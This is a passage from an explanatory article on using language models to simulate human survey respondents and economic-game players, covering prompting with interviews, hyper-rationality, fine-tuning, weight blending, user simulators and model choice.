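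Claude Opus 5.5 then answered the General Social Survey as each person. Given only their demographic details, it matched 60.4% of their answers, barely more than the 59.3% from always choosing the most common answer. With the interview and other survey answers, it matched 72.8%. People matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time.

The richer prompts also closed 57% of the gap in variety between simulated and real answers. The standard deviation of simulated answers rose from 70% of the real figure with demographic details alone to 87% with interviews and surveys. Simulated experiments still exaggerated the effects of treatments, but typically by a factor of 4.9 instead of 8.2.

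Interviews and surveys did not reduce hyper-rationality compared with demographic details. Hyper-rationality is the tendency of simulated participants to make the choice that earns them the most money more often than people do. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other has no say. A player who cares only about earnings keeps everything, but many people share. The study measured how much closer the average outcome in five such games was to the earnings-maximising choice than to people's behaviour. The score was 0.042 with demographic details and 0.043 with interviews and surveys, against a human baseline of 0.013.

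The richer information did not improve predictions for individuals either. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographic details and 0.29 with the richer information, while predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The researchers suggest that interviews reveal the values people express, but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake.

Hyper-rationality differs from hyper-accuracy because keeping all the money is a choice rather than a factual answer, so training for truthfulness is an unlikely cause. A preference for textbook solutions, which Shapira and colleagues considered as an explanation for their own results, would fit better. But the study has no base model for comparison, so it can't show that tuning was responsible.

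The researchers also trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews and answers. This training raised its accuracy on the social survey to 75.2% and further reduced most of the distortions. In the economic games, however, it made simulated participants too generous instead of too selfish, and nearly all of them gave the same answer.

The study did not test truthfulness. Unlike prompting, which leaves the weights unchanged, training can damage the assistant. The researchers caution that it may reduce performance on tasks outside the training data.

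### Blending weights and simulating users

A developer who has both a base model and its tuned version can also blend them by averaging each pair of weights:

$$\theta_{\text{blend}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}.$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives the base model, and setting it to 1 gives the tuned one. The effect of blending on the answers is hard to predict because a model's output doesn't change in proportion to its weights. As a rough guide, suppose blending averages the log-odds of a correct answer. If the base model answers a question correctly 30% of the time and the tuned model 96%, an equal blend would be right 76% of the time.

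In this simplified picture, blending restores some human error by making Ms. Huang more likely to say that adults have 190 bones, but it makes the assistant more likely to say so too. Researchers could still learn from blending by scoring a series of blends on both TruthfulQA and Psych-201. The scores would show how much truthfulness falls with each gain in human-likeness, and whether some blends improve one without harming the other.

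User simulators avoid the compromise by using separate models for the assistant and the simulated user. A developer trains a model on the human side of recorded conversations, so it learns to produce the vague requests, typing errors and changes of mind that an assistant has to handle. The training works much as it did for Centaur, with users' messages in place of experimental choices. Nobody relies on such a model for facts, so its false statements do no harm. But people seldom reveal in conversation how they would answer a quiz or divide $10, so a good user simulator may still imitate experimental participants poorly.

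### Choosing a model

For answering questions, a tuned model is generally the most truthful option. For simulating people, the best choice depends on what data the researcher has. If they have a long record of someone's choices, a large base model is a sensible starting point, and Centaur may do better if the task resembles those in its training data. If they have no such record and want to know how a population divides on a question, a large tuned model that states percentages is usually better than its base model, though less dependable on divisive questions.

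Researchers with data from a pilot survey can use it to correct a tuned model's averages, which takes little effort and is enough for many polls. Training a model on the data makes sense when they need realistic variety or plan to run many similar studies, but they must keep some of the data out of training to check the results. If the simulated participants have to learn over a whole session, the check should include complete sessions that the model generates alone, because a model can predict the next choice well and still behave unrealistically.

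A developer who needs both a truthful assistant and realistic simulated participants can use different weights for each. Corrections like Centaur's are small and leave the original model intact, so the developer can keep one copy of the base model with two sets of corrections, loading one set to answer users and the other to simulate participants.
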